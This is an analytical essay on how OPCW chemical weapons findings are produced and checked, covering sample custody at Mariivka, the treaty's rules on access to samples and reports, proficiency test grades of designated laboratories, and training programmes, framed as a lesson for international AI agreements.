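# OPCW designated laboratories, member states' dependence on chemical weapons findings, and what this means for AI agreements

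## How a chemical weapons finding is made and what a member state can check

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 29 April 1997, is a treaty that bans chemical weapons and provides for inspectors to check that its members comply. WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide*, a handbook for a student simulation of the United Nations, gives the number of member states as 193. Israel has signed but not ratified the treaty, and Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have done neither. The members run the treaty through the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

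When a government alleges a chemical attack, OPCW staff gather or receive samples, send them to laboratories and write a report. Other governments rely on that report when they condemn a state or impose sanctions on it. Most could not repeat the analysis, since in March 2026 only 24 member states had a laboratory that the OPCW had designated to analyse its environmental samples. An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) could put governments in a similar position, because few countries have companies that train the most capable models.

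### The Convention's organs

Article VIII of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* establishes three organs of the OPCW. One is the Conference of the States Parties, which normally meets every year and in which every member state has a seat and one vote. Delegates first try to decide matters of substance by consensus. If they can't, the chairman defers the vote for 24 hours, after which two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide.

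The Conference elects the Executive Council's 41 members for two years by a regional formula that includes nine from Africa, nine from Asia, and ten from Western Europe and other states. As a rule, 16 of the seats go to the states with the largest chemical industries in their regions. The Council needs two-thirds of all its members, or 28 votes, to make a substantive decision.

The Technical Secretariat is the OPCW's permanent staff, including its inspectors. It is led by a Director-General, whom the Conference appoints for four years. Members of the Secretariat may not take instructions from any government.

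The convention has three annexes, which bind members as fully as its articles do, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*. Two of them matter for checking a finding. The Verification Annex sets the rules for inspections and samples, and the Confidentiality Annex sets the rules on who may see what.

According to Arms Control Today's *OPCW Visits Ukraine on Chemical Weapons Allegations*, the OPCW formally begins work on alleged use only after at least one member has made a specific, substantiated request. Under Article IX, a state may demand a challenge inspection anywhere on another member's territory, and the Council can stop it only by a three-quarter vote of all its members within 12 hours. Under Article X, a state that believes it has been attacked with chemical weapons may ask for assistance, and the Director-General must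 then open an investigation within 24 hours. A state can also ask the Secretariat for only a technical evaluation of chemicals under Article VIII, paragraph 38(e), as Ukraine has done since 2024. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria has a separate mandate.

### One set of samples, from Mariivka to The Hague

The OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025) gives an unusually full public account of how samples travel. On 28 February 2025, a small drone approached a Ukrainian border guards' post near the village of Mariivka, on the Dnieper, and the head of the group fired at it from about 30 metres. The drone came down and burned, and one of the men sent to put out the fire saw two grenades beside it.

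The next day, with several cameras recording, investigators from the Security Service of Ukraine took seven samples: the two grenades, soil from beside one grenade, vegetation from beside the other, the remains of the drone, and two control samples. A control sample comes from ground near the suspected site, in this case about 15 metres away. If chemists find the same chemical there, it may have come from something other than the grenade.

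The investigators sealed each sample and filled in a chain-of-custody form, which records who held it and when. No OPCW inspector was present. The Secretariat's team came later, so its confidence in this first stage of custody rests on Ukrainian seals, forms and video. The team checked that the seals were intact and examined the metadata of the digital files. It also interviewed six people, with only the witness, the team and an interpreter in the room.

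This checking depends more on investigation than on chemistry, and it does not always succeed. OPCW (2025), a report on three earlier incidents, describes a video camera whose clock had reset when someone changed the batteries. The team resolved the problem by comparing footage from other cameras, but it could not confirm the date of a photograph that a witness had taken on his phone.

The team then put each Mariivka sample in a second sealed package and shipped it to the OPCW's own laboratory. Observers from Ukraine's mission to the OPCW watched the staff open the packages. The staff drew solvent extracts from the soil, vegetation and grenades, wiped the drone's frame with solvent, and divided each extract into identical portions, or splits. The Director-General chose two designated laboratories, which are national laboratories that the OPCW has qualified through regular tests. Each received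 one set of splits and worked separately. Paragraph 57 of Part II of the Verification Annex requires at least two designated laboratories for any analysis that inspectors send off-site.

Chemists make most identifications by gas chromatography–mass spectrometry (GC–MS). The gas chromatograph separates a mixture, because different compounds take different times to pass through a long, thin column. The mass spectrometer then breaks each compound into charged fragments and measures their masses. The chemist compares the resulting pattern with that of a known reference substance. Laboratories also run blanks, clean materials that go through every step alongside the real sample, to reveal contamination from glassware or instruments. According to the OPCW factsheet *Sampling and Analysis*, GC–MS usually detects compounds at about one part per million. Inspectors in Syria also used infrared and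 Raman spectroscopy, which quickly indicate a chemical's class.

For Mariivka the Secretariat asked the laboratories to look for the chemicals on the Convention's schedules, for their precursors and breakdown products, and for explosives and riot control agents. It also wanted to know about anything they could confidently identify below one part per million. They found 2-chlorobenzylidenemalononitrile, the tear gas that police forces know as CS, and several related compounds. Their results, in short:

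| Sample | Laboratory 1 | Laboratory 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grenade 1 | CS and related compounds | CS and related compounds |
| Vegetation near grenade 1 | CS and related compounds | CS and related compounds |
| Grenade 2 (burned) | Related compounds, no CS | CS and related compounds |
| Soil near grenade 2 | Explosives only | CS, a related compound, explosives |
| Control soil, 15 metres away | Nothing relevant | CS |
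| Control vegetation, 15 metres away | Nothing relevant | Nothing relevant |
| Wipe of the drone's frame | Nothing relevant | CS |

The laboratories agreed on the unburned grenade and the plants beside it, but in four of the seven samples Laboratory 2 found CS and Laboratory 1 did not. Where the team indicated how much CS these four contained, it described the amount as low or very low. The most likely explanation is that Laboratory 2 could detect smaller traces or was more willing to report them.

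Contamination inside Laboratory 2 is a possible but weaker explanation, because the same laboratory found nothing in the control vegetation. If the trace in the control soil was real, the CS could have drifted from the burning grenade or been left over from October 2024, when a CS grenade landed at the same post. The published table gives the compounds' names and registry numbers but no concentrations, spectra or blank results, so an outside chemist cannot tell which explanation is right.

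In the report's detailed results, the team wrote that "one designated laboratory" had found CS in the control soil and on the drone. In the conclusions, it wrote that the soil and the wipe "contained CS at very low levels", so a diplomat who reads only the conclusions will not learn that the laboratories differed. This does not undermine the main result, since both laboratories found CS in the unburned grenade.

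Errors can also enter when laboratory results are compiled. In March 2025 the Secretariat corrected its five-week-old report on the earlier incidents. One laboratory had found CS itself in a soil sample, but the original text reported only a breakdown product of CS (OPCW, 2025). This mistake understated the evidence. A government that held only the published report had no laboratory document to check it against.

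### Why the laboratories have no names

Readers of the Mariivka report know the two laboratories only by number. The OPCW states on its *Designated Laboratories* page that it does not publicly disclose which laboratories contribute to which activity, and that all of them work under strict confidentiality agreements. The stated purpose is to protect the integrity, independence and credibility of their results.

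The laboratory's name is presumably withheld because a designated laboratory is a national institution, and in some countries it belongs to the defence ministry. If the name were public, a government that disliked the result could put pressure on the laboratory or its host state, or dismiss the chemistry because of the laboratory's nationality. Anonymity shifts the argument from the laboratory to the OPCW, which chose and tested it.

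The same policy also means that a government without a laboratory cannot find out from published sources whether either laboratory belongs to the accuser or one of its allies. It has to trust that the Director-General chose sensibly and that two laboratories working separately would not make the same mistake. The OPCW's statement covers only public disclosure, so it does not rule out telling a state more in confidence, but the Convention does not entitle uninvolved members to be told.

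### Who may keep a sample and who sees the data

The general rules for inspections are in Part II of the Verification Annex, which the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* reproduces in full. Part XI adds rules for alleged use, which take precedence where the two differ. What a member state can check depends almost entirely on whether it is the inspected state, meaning the one on whose territory the inspectors work.

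The inspected state is well placed to check a finding. Its representatives may observe all the inspectors' activities (Part II, paragraph 49). It may keep portions of every sample or take duplicates, and be present when inspectors analyse samples on site (paragraph 54). If there is too little material for duplicates, it can ask for any left after off-site analysis (Part XI, paragraph 18). The inspectors give it their preliminary findings in writing before they leave (Part II, paragraph 60), and it can have its comments attached to the final report of an ordinary inspection (paragraph 63).

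A state that requests a challenge inspection in another state can check much less. Under Article IX, paragraph 12, it may send an observer only if the inspected state agrees, and the inspectors must record a refusal in their final report. The inspectors must keep the observer informed, and the observer can make recommendations (Part X, paragraph 55). No paragraph entitles the requesting state to a portion of a sample.

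| | Inspected state | Requesting state, if a different one | All other members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the inspectors at work | Yes | Through an observer, if the inspected state agrees | No |
| Keeping a portion or duplicate | Yes | No right | No right |
| Copies of the data gathered | On request, for data about its facilities | No right | No right |
| Final report on alleged use | Yes | Yes | Yes |
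| Comment on a challenge inspection | Yes, sent to the Council and then to all members | Yes, on the same terms | May send views to the Director-General |

A state's right to the raw data is less clear. The laboratories produce spectra, calibration records and blanks, and the Secretariat compiles the results into the report (Part II, paragraph 58). The inspected state may ask for copies of "information and data gathered about its facility(ies)" (paragraph 50). That wording suits a chemical plant, but a state that wanted the spectrum of a soil extract from a battlefield would have to argue that the wording covers it.

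Other member states depend on the report. In an investigation of alleged use, the Director-General must promptly send the preliminary and final reports to the Council and all members (Part XI, paragraph 23). Inspectors must describe where and when they took samples and include supporting evidence, such as interview records and the results of scientific analyses (paragraph 25). Under Part II, the Secretariat must also include detailed information on the laboratories' equipment and methods. A competent reader can therefore judge whether the method was suitable, but not whether the chemists applied it well.

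The treaty generally keeps what inspectors learn confidential. The drafters had chemical companies and military sites in mind, and the treaty requires the OPCW to take every precaution to protect what it learns there. Reports of ordinary inspections are confidential (Part II, paragraph 62). After a challenge inspection, the Secretariat keeps the detailed information in an appendix that does not leave its premises (Part X, paragraph 59). Under the Confidentiality Annex, staff may not tell one state what they learn about another (paragraph 7), and where necessary they must rework a report into a less sensitive form before sending it out (paragraph 17). Members routinely receive only states' own declarations, general reports on the results of verification, and anything else the treaty entitles them to (paragraph 2(b)). That includes reports on alleged use, which must go to every member and are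 the most valuable of these entitlements for a state without a laboratory.

That duty applies to investigations under Articles IX and X. Ukraine instead asked for technical help, and the Secretariat delivered the Mariivka report to Ukraine, which on the same day asked the OPCW to declassify it, circulate it to all members and publish it on its website. Paragraph 2(c) of the Confidentiality Annex allows the OPCW to release any information with the express consent of the state it concerns. On a natural reading, the other 192 members would have had no claim to the report if Ukraine had not asked for its release. A government that uses this procedure can read the result before deciding whether to make it public. The public record does not show how many unhelpful results governments have withheld.

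The rights to duplicate samples and observers also depend on where the inspection takes place, not on who is accused. Britain and the United States have accused Russia of using riot control agents and the choking agent chloropicrin in Ukraine, according to The Moscow Times' *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Says Banned Gas Found in Ukraine Samples* (2024), and Russia and Ukraine have accused each other. Russia would have no right under Part II to a duplicate of samples taken on Ukrainian soil. Where the accused government controls the site, as in parts of Syria, it gets the duplicates and the observers, and its accusers get neither.

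### Presence, use and attribution

A chemical weapons finding can contain up to three claims: that a certain chemical was present, that someone used it as a weapon, and that a particular party did so. Governments and newspapers often treat these as one claim, but each rests on different evidence, and laboratory analysis settles only whether the chemical was present.

Laboratory tests cannot always settle even whether a chemical was present. If two laboratories find the tear gas CS in the same grenade, there is little doubt that it was there. The finding is less certain if only one of them detects it, at the limit of what its instruments can measure. A negative result is also ambiguous, because the chemical may have broken down or washed away before anyone took the sample.

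Whether a toxic chemical counts as a chemical weapon depends on its purpose. The Convention permits toxic chemicals for uses including industry, research, medicine and domestic riot control. Many police forces lawfully own the tear gas CS, so a laboratory that identifies it has not by itself established a breach. Arms Control Today's *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* explained in its account of the three earlier incidents that using CS in a conflict breaches the Convention. The evidence that CS had been used as a weapon came from grenades beside front-line dugouts and witnesses who heard a drone release its load.

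The Mariivka team did not explicitly take that step. It concluded that the samples came from beside the post and contained CS or related compounds. The OPCW's summary of the earlier incidents is similarly restrained. The word "use" in the magazine's headline is a fair inference from the evidence, but not a finding the team stated.

In one Syrian case, a laboratory could have supplied only a small part of the evidence that OPCW investigators lacked. Arms Control Law's *Investigation of alleged CW use in Syria*, a survey of the reports from 2013 to 2015, quotes a list of what they would have needed for a more confident finding. The list includes a visit to the site, video of the incident, X-rays and other medical records, remnants of the munition, an unfired munition of the same type for comparison, blood or tissue samples taken promptly, and soil from the surroundings.

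Chemical analysis can help with attribution. Batches of the same agent contain different impurities depending on the raw materials and the route of synthesis, so a chemist with a reference sample from a known stockpile can look for a match. Under Part XI, paragraph 26 of the treaty, inspectors must report any impurities or other information that might help to identify a weapon's origin.

The science of tracing chemical samples to their source is still developing. In 2020 the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, drew the Director-General's attention to a proposal for a working group on the subject (OPCW, 2020). A working group on chemical forensics has since completed its term (*TWG on Chemical Forensics End of Mandate Report*, OPCW, 2026). Even a very good match only links a sample to a factory or stockpile. Investigators have to use flight records, munition fragments,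 intercepted messages and testimony to establish who fired the weapon.

The OPCW has mostly kept confirming a chemical separate from identifying who used it. Its first report on Ukraine, OPCW (2024), covered samples from a trench and included the usual confirmation by two laboratories. The OPCW stressed at the time that it had not tried to identify the chemical's source. Investigators can name a user in Syrian cases because member states voted in 2018 to allow it.

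### Three kinds of dependence

A member state may therefore depend on others for access, analysis or judgement. *Dependence for access* means that it can reach the site, the witnesses or the samples only if someone else lets it or acts for it. *Dependence for analysis* means that it has no laboratory able to identify the chemicals in a real sample, often at trace levels and in dirty soil. *Dependence for judgement* means that it has nobody who can tell whether the published results support the conclusion.

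Limited access constrains even the OPCW. Its Fact-Finding Mission could not visit Ltamenah, Syria, soon after an incident there in March 2017. OPCW (2017) described how the mission interviewed witnesses and received environmental samples from others. In Douma the following year, the team collected environmental samples itself, with Syrian representatives present. According to OPCW (2018), it also gathered or received samples in an unnamed neighbouring country. Laboratories then analysed the samples the team had prioritised, so a state reading the results depends on the team's selection as much as on the chemistry.

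An excellent designated laboratory does little to reduce a member state's dependence on the OPCW for the Mariivka finding if that state was not the one inspected. Such a state has no right to a duplicate sample. Its chemists can buy CS, run it through their instruments and confirm that they would recognise it, but this way they learn nothing about the soil at Mariivka. If the Director-General chose their laboratory, the chemists would hold a split under a confidentiality agreement, but their government would have no right under the Convention to use the result as a private check on the OPCW.

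Chemical expertise helps a member state judge a finding. Chemists who regularly analyse such samples would quickly notice that the laboratories in the Mariivka case differed on four of the seven samples. They would know whether such a gap is normal at those concentrations, and they would ask for the results from the blanks. A foreign ministry without chemists would probably read only the conclusions, where the disagreement does not appear.

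A country with a sample but no laboratory is in some ways better off than one with a laboratory but no sample. It can keep its duplicate under paragraph 54 and send it to a friendly government for analysis. It then depends on that government's chemistry, and that government may have its own interests in the case, but the country has two sources to compare where other members have one. Counting laboratories is therefore an imperfect way to measure who can check a chemical weapons finding, because the right to a sample depends on where it was taken, and reading a report critically requires only a few trained people.

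## What test scores show about which countries have qualified laboratories

The OPCW publishes its rules for designating laboratories and the grades each one receives, so even a government with no chemists can follow how each laboratory is assessed. The results confirm that most qualified laboratories are in rich countries, though some laboratories in rich countries have failed and some in poorer ones have earned top grades. There are 24 designated laboratories, but fewer than 24 states have a working one.

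### How a laboratory qualifies

Any laboratory in any member state may seek designation. In the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (23 March 2026), the Director-General lists three conditions. The laboratory must hold accreditation for analysing chemical warfare agents under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. It must have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests. Its three most recent grades must be three A's, or two A's and a B. To keep its designation, it must normally take a test at least once every calendar year.

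The OPCW runs two of these tests a year, starting in April and October. One designated laboratory hides chemicals in the samples, and another helps to evaluate the answers. Participants have 15 days to report their results after opening the samples, according to *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* (2025), an article by Dstl, the British defence laboratory at Porton Down. They then discuss provisional grades with the Secretariat and have two weeks to comment. The schedule for the April 2026 test assigned a Belgian laboratory to prepare the samples and a Chinese one to evaluate the results (OPCW, 2025). Such pairings make it harder for a government to dismiss the grades as the work of one bloc.

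| Grade | What the laboratory did |
|---|---|
| A | Identified every hidden chemical, with sufficient data for each |
| B | Identified all but one, with sufficient data |
| C | Missed more than one, but identified more than it missed |
| D | Identified fewer than half |
| F | Reported a relevant chemical that was not there (a false positive) |
| F* | Did not submit its report on time |

A laboratory gets no credit for naming a chemical unless its data prove the identification. In the 58th test, Hungary's military laboratory reported all seven hidden chemicals but got a D because its data were insufficient for all of them. The penalty for a false positive is heavier. In the 57th test, Algeria's gendarmerie laboratory documented six of the seven chemicals, which would normally earn a B, but it got an F because it also reported a compound that the evaluators classified as a false positive. The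 heavier penalty makes sense because OPCW reports can lead to sanctions, and a false positive could incriminate an innocent state, whereas a missed chemical may leave an attack unproven.

Laboratories can receive an A without taking a test. The two laboratories that prepare the samples and evaluate the answers can each receive an A for that work. Some other laboratories receive an A for a test they did not take, under criteria that the Conference adopted in 2015 (decision C-20/DEC.4). Sixteen of the 89 grades in the March 2026 table are of this second kind, including two of the latest three A's for each of the French and Dutch laboratories.

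### How Poland's laboratory fell below the standard

A laboratory of the Polish armed forces got an A in both the 54th test, in 2023, and the 56th, which began in October 2024. In the 57th, in 2025, it identified five of the seven chemicals and got a C. One of the two it missed was methylphosphonic acid, the stable compound that remains after the nerve agents sarin, soman and VX break down. The other was N-methyl-N-propylethanimidamide, an amidine. Amidines form part of the molecular structure of several Novichok agents, which are nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed.

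Two A's and a C do not meet the standard, so one poor test disqualified the laboratory. Under guidelines that the Executive Council adopted in June 2000 (decision EC-XX/DEC.3), the OPCW can respond to an unsuccessful performance by suspending the laboratory while leaving its designation in place, or by withdrawing the designation. In both cases the Director-General stops choosing the laboratory to analyse real samples, although it may perform other tasks for the OPCW.

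In March 2026 the OPCW listed 29 laboratories, four of them suspended. It did not name the four, but exactly four laboratories fail the three-test rule based on their published grades: those of Poland, Japan and Romania, and one of India's two, the Centre for Analysis of Chemical Toxins at the Indian Institute of Chemical Technology. Japan's grades since 2023 are A, C, C and B.

Poland's laboratory also took the 58th test and documented all seven chemicals, but it received no grade because it had entered as a trial participant. Its C therefore remains among its latest three grades until it has taken three more graded tests, the third of which is due to start in April 2027. Japan has had two bad results to Poland's one, but under the three-test rule it could recover sooner, with A's in the two tests of 2026, because its latest grade is a B.

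The OPCW's status notes do not include a performance threshold for withdrawing a laboratory's designation rather than suspending it. Withdrawal seems to be rare. Romania's laboratory got a C in 2022 and then a B, a D, a C and another B. It cannot have met the standard at any point in that run, but it was still on the list in March 2026. A laboratory can also recover from an F. Australia's got one in 2018 and then a B and two A's, and it was on the list in March 2021.

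### The 57th and 58th tests

OPCW (2025) evaluates the 57th test and covers April to August 2025. OPCW (2026) evaluates the 58th and covers October 2025 to March 2026. OPCW (2025) also describes the 56th test, which is a useful comparison. The table leaves out the trial participants and the two assisting laboratories in each test.

| | 56th test | 57th test | 58th test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden chemicals | 8 | 7 | 7 |
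| Graded laboratories | 24 | 17 | 25 |
| A | 7 | 2 | 12 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| C | 6 | 8 | 3 |
| D | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| F | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| F* | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the 57th test, only Australia and Türkiye earned an A by analysing the samples. In the 58th, twelve laboratories did, two each from China and Russia and one each from India, Iran, Pakistan, Singapore, Slovakia, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States.

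The jump from two A's to twelve in six months is not a good measure of how much the world's laboratories improved. It is partly due to who took part, since 14 of the 25 graded laboratories in the 58th test were on the OPCW's list, against seven of 17 in the 57th. The 58th test was probably also easier, because nine of the eleven laboratories graded in both tests rose by exactly one grade and none fell.

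The choice of chemicals probably explains much of this. The 57th test contained an amidine, and at least 11 of the 16 laboratories that reported on time did not mention it. The 56th test contained a different amidine, and all 16 laboratories that reported on time but scored below an A missed it. Ten of those 16 also missed a breakdown product of the Novichok agent A-234. The 58th test contained no amidine. Most of its chemicals were related to mustard gas, while one was related to sarin and one to soman.

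A laboratory's grade therefore depends partly on which test it takes. Under the three-test rule, a C from a hard test in April counts the same as a C from an easier one in October. The pattern also suggests that fewer laboratories can detect traces of Novichok agents than are designated. In the 56th test, the seven laboratories that found the amidine belonged to China, India, Pakistan, Poland, Russia (two) and Sweden.

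Some laboratories in rich countries did badly in each of the three tests. Denmark's laboratory reported four of the eight chemicals in the 56th test and had sufficient data for none, and Japan's got a C. The German, Belgian, Spanish and South Korean laboratories each missed the amidine and got a B. Italy's customs laboratory got a D in the 57th test and a C in the 58th. Of these seven countries, only Denmark and Italy had no designated laboratory in March 2026.

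The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for Authentic Environmental Sample Analysis* (2021) reported three suspended laboratories without naming them. The only laboratories on that list that failed the three-test rule were France's, with two B's and an A; Spain's, with a C and two A's; and one of Russia's. France, a permanent member of the UN Security Council, therefore apparently had no laboratory that could receive OPCW samples at the time. Britain's laboratory at Porton Down received samples for the 48th test in 2020 and then asked to withdraw without penalty. The OPCW agreed, and the laboratory kept its status without a graded test that year.

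### Where the designated laboratories are

The Convention divides its members into five regional groups for elections to the Executive Council. The table below sorts the March 2026 list by those groups. The last column leaves out states whose only laboratory appears to be suspended, judging by its grades.

| Regional group | Member states | Laboratories | States with a laboratory | States with one in good standing |
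|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asia | 56 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Western Europe and other states | 29 | 14 | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 193 | 29 | 24 | 21 |

Nearly half of the Western group's members have a designated laboratory, compared with one in eight of the Asian group's and none of Africa's. The final column matters most for an actual investigation. Poland's and Romania's laboratories could not receive samples, which left Russia as the only state in the Eastern European group whose laboratories could, at a time when Russia and Ukraine were accusing each other of chemical attacks. Slovakia could change that, since its military laboratory got a C, a B and an A in the last three tests. An A in the next test would give it the required grades, though it would also need accreditation.

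Eighteen of the 24 countries with designated laboratories are high-income under the World Bank's classification for the year to June 2026, and they have 21 of the 29 laboratories. Brazil, China, Iran and Türkiye are upper-middle-income, India and Pakistan are lower-middle-income, and none is low-income. The high-income count depends slightly on the year, because Russia joined that group only in 2024.

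The description is still misleading about who can do the work. The six middle-income states on the list have more than two-fifths of the world's population. In March 2026, seven of their eight laboratories were in good standing, compared with 18 of the 21 in high-income states. Several rich countries, including Canada, Italy and Denmark, have no laboratory on the list.

Military interest is probably as important as income. At least 19 of the 29 laboratories have names that refer to defence, an army or the military. Iran, which suffered Iraqi chemical attacks in the 1980s, has had a laboratory with straight A's in the published tables since 2018. A government that already pays for chemical defence has the chemists, the instruments and a reason to keep them in practice. Even a rich government that doesn't would have to hire the chemists and buy the instruments mainly to take the OPCW's tests.

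### A longer list, but not a larger working network

The OPCW's status notes, issued after some of its tests, make it possible to follow the total over five years.

| Date | Designated laboratories | States | Suspended | Able to receive samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | 23 | 20 | 3 | 20 |
| August 2021 | 24 | 21 | 3 | 21 |
| August 2022 | 25 | 21 | 0 | 25 |
| September 2023 | 26 | 21 | 1 | 25 |
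| March 2026 | 29 | 24 | 4 | 25 |

The middle rows come from OPCW (2021) and the OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2022 and 2023). The list has grown by a quarter since March 2021, but the number of laboratories that could receive a real sample was the same in August 2022 and March 2026, at 25 laboratories in 21 states.

All 23 laboratories on the March 2021 list were also on the March 2026 list. The six additions were Brazil's army laboratory, second laboratories in India and South Korea, and the laboratories of Japan, Poland and Türkiye. By March 2026, three of these six had fallen below the standard, compared with one of the original 23. Six is a small sample, but the difference suggests that new laboratories have more trouble keeping their designation than established ones, which would slow any attempt to widen the network.

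In May 2025 Dstl said the network had 30 laboratories in 25 countries. If that count was right, at least one state joined after September 2023 and dropped out before March 2026, because every state on the 2023 list was still on the March 2026 list. This would be the clearest case in these figures of a state losing its designation completely.

The March 2026 list may already be out of date. Participants in the 59th test were due to discuss their provisional grades on 14 July 2026, and the previous year's April test took about a month to go from that stage to published results. Neither the Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *Documents published in August 2026*, which runs to 24 August, nor the 25 newest entries in its *OPCW institutional documents*, which date from 14 September to 2 November, include a later status note. But the archive warns that its catalogue is incomplete, so the OPCW may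 have issued a newer list.

### Blood, urine and toxins

The OPCW designates laboratories for biomedical samples, such as blood and urine, separately from soil, water and wipe samples. Biomedical samples can show that a particular person absorbed a chemical. According to the OPCW, analysing them requires more sensitive instruments, specialised methods and experience with biological material.

The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Biomedical Samples* (2024) cites the same founding decisions of 1997 and 2000 as the environmental list. The Secretariat holds biomedical tests less often than environmental ones, only once a year, so a laboratory that fails has to wait a year to try again. The tenth test ran from February to August 2025 (OPCW, 2025). If a newcomer must also pass three in a row, it needs about two and a half years to qualify, compared with about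 15 months for environmental samples. For the eleventh test, in 2026, the OPCW scheduled Porton Down to prepare the samples and China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences to evaluate the results.

The OPCW does not yet designate laboratories for biological toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. The Convention's strictest schedule includes two of them, ricin and saxitoxin. Ricin, which comes from castor beans, is a large protein and needs different methods from a small molecule like sarin, so a good record in the ordinary tests does not prove that a laboratory can identify it.

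The Secretariat organised seven toxin exercises and one trial test between 2016 and 2024, and a second trial test, on ricin, from August 2025 to March 2026. For the ricin test, 23 states nominated 31 laboratories (OPCW, 2026). Three withdrew after receiving samples and two became trial participants. Of the remaining 26, 21 got an A, three a B and two a D, and none reported a false positive.

These grades are not comparable with those of the environmental tests, though they look much better. The laboratories were looking for a single toxin, and they knew it was ricin. The OPCW laboratory prepared the samples and evaluated the answers without outside help. The Secretariat ran the test in line with the international standard for proficiency testing but not formally under it.

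The Secretariat described this trial as a second step towards an official test. Participation was voluntary and did not affect a laboratory's existing status. The Conference set the conditions for designation in 1997, so member states would presumably also have to approve a scheme for toxins. The archive's newest OPCW entries, up to 2 November 2026, include no such approval. They include a 14 October invitation for African member states to apply for a research fellowship on toxin analysis in 2027.

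### What the grades leave out

The published grades do not show which laboratories the OPCW uses. In March 2026 the Director-General could choose from 25, and he might use many of them or the same few each time. Because the choice is confidential, a state that is reassured to see Brazil or Pakistan on the list does not know whether a laboratory in either country has ever analysed a sample from Syria or Ukraine.

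A grade also cannot predict how a laboratory will perform near its instruments' detection limits. The two designated laboratories in the Mariivka case disagreed on four of seven samples. Organisers of a proficiency test can mark answers right or wrong because they know what they put in the samples, but there is no known answer for a real sample.

The tests also cover only chemistry, not the conclusions about use and attribution that cause most of the political disputes. An A is good evidence that a country's chemists can identify a nerve agent's breakdown products, but no evidence that its government would read an investigation report fairly.

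The grades cover only countries that take part, and some of the others may have good analytical chemists who have never tried for designation. About 35 member states either had a designated laboratory in March 2026 or had a laboratory that took part in the 56th, 57th or 58th test. Eleven of these had no designated laboratory, and six of the eleven were African. Nearly 160 other members took part in none of these tests.

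## What training programmes in Africa and Latin America have achieved

Since 2019 the OPCW has run a project to help laboratories in Africa and Latin America qualify for designation. In March 2026 the two regions had 85 member states and one designated laboratory, Brazil's, which had started taking the OPCW's tests nine years before the project began. An Algerian laboratory qualified in July 2024 but was no longer designated by March 2026. Some laboratories that have never qualified have made clearer progress. In the 58th proficiency test, the laboratories of Nigeria, South Africa and the Brazilian navy each missed an A grade by one chemical.

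### What the training consists of

Britain funds the main project through a voluntary contribution, paid on top of its compulsory dues. According to the University of Helsinki's *Laboratories from Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean Work Towards OPCW Designation* (2021), the project was in its second phase by March 2021 and was training chemists from Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria. The fourth phase ended in 2023 and covered six laboratories in the same four countries (OPCW, 2023).

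The OPCW did not name the six laboratories in its announcements. Judging by course attendance, four seem to have been in Brazil and Chile, which would leave one each in Kenya and Nigeria. Those two are almost certainly Kenya's Government Chemist's Department and the central laboratory of Nigeria's food and drug regulator, NAFDAC, because no other laboratory from either country took part in the 55th to 58th tests.

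Two institutes with designated laboratories did most of the teaching. The Finnish Institute for Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention (VERIFIN) taught participants from Africa, and Spain's National Institute of Aerospace Technology (INTA) taught those from Latin America. The table combines the Helsinki figures with OPCW (2021) on the online seminars, OPCW (2022) on the Finnish programme, OPCW (2022) on the Spanish course and OPCW (2024) on the most recent course.

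| Date | Teacher | Length | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | VERIFIN | 5 days | 17 from Kenya and Nigeria |
| March 2021 | INTA | 12 days, in two parts | 12 from Brazil and Chile |
| December 2021 | INTA, online | 5 days | 14 from Brazil and Chile |
| January to March 2022 | VERIFIN | About 9 weeks | 13 from Kenya and Nigeria |
| March 2022 | INTA | 12 days | 14 from Brazil and Chile |
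| March 2024 | OPCW, at its own centre | 5 days | 6 from Kenya and Nigeria |

The courses prepare chemists for the proficiency test. Each participating laboratory receives two sets of three samples. Each set has one sample containing the hidden chemicals at only one to ten parts per million, one control and one blank, and the laboratory does not know which is which. It must confirm each identification with at least two techniques and document every step from the sample to the result.

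For the nine-week programme in 2022, VERIFIN supplied practice samples for the Kenyan and Nigerian laboratories to analyse. It then coached each laboratory individually and brought them together to compare experiences. In the fourth phase, the Secretariat and the two institutes ran exercises simulating a full test, and OPCW staff made individual evaluation visits. The 2024 course covered analytical protocols, sample preparation and report writing.

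Laboratories typically start with an easier exercise, the Chemical Analysis Competency Test, before they enter a proficiency test. According to its page on designated laboratories, the OPCW also runs a twinning programme in which a designated laboratory and one seeking designation exchange staff for training and mentoring.

Germany has paid for a second project in Africa, and the European Union has supported twinning. The OPCW's announcements give dates and attendance but no costs, so we can't use them to calculate the cost of raising a laboratory by one grade.

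### Brazil's army laboratory

The Brazilian army's Chemical Analysis Laboratory first took an OPCW test in 2010 and gained its accreditation in November 2015. Brazil was investing in such laboratories because it was hosting several large international events, including the 2014 World Cup and the 2016 Olympics. The laboratory's early results were poor and, by its own account, most of its errors were in its reports.

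The staff corrected these faults and divided up the work. One team prepares the samples, another runs the instruments, a third interprets the data and a fourth writes the report, which everyone then reviews. If a suspected compound is missing from the spectral databases, the laboratory can also synthesise it and compare it directly with the sample.

In 2021, 11 years after its first test, the laboratory became the first in Latin America and the Caribbean to be designated by the OPCW. The British-funded project probably contributed little to this. It started only two years before the designation, when the laboratory was already accredited, and the OPCW has not named the laboratory as a participant.

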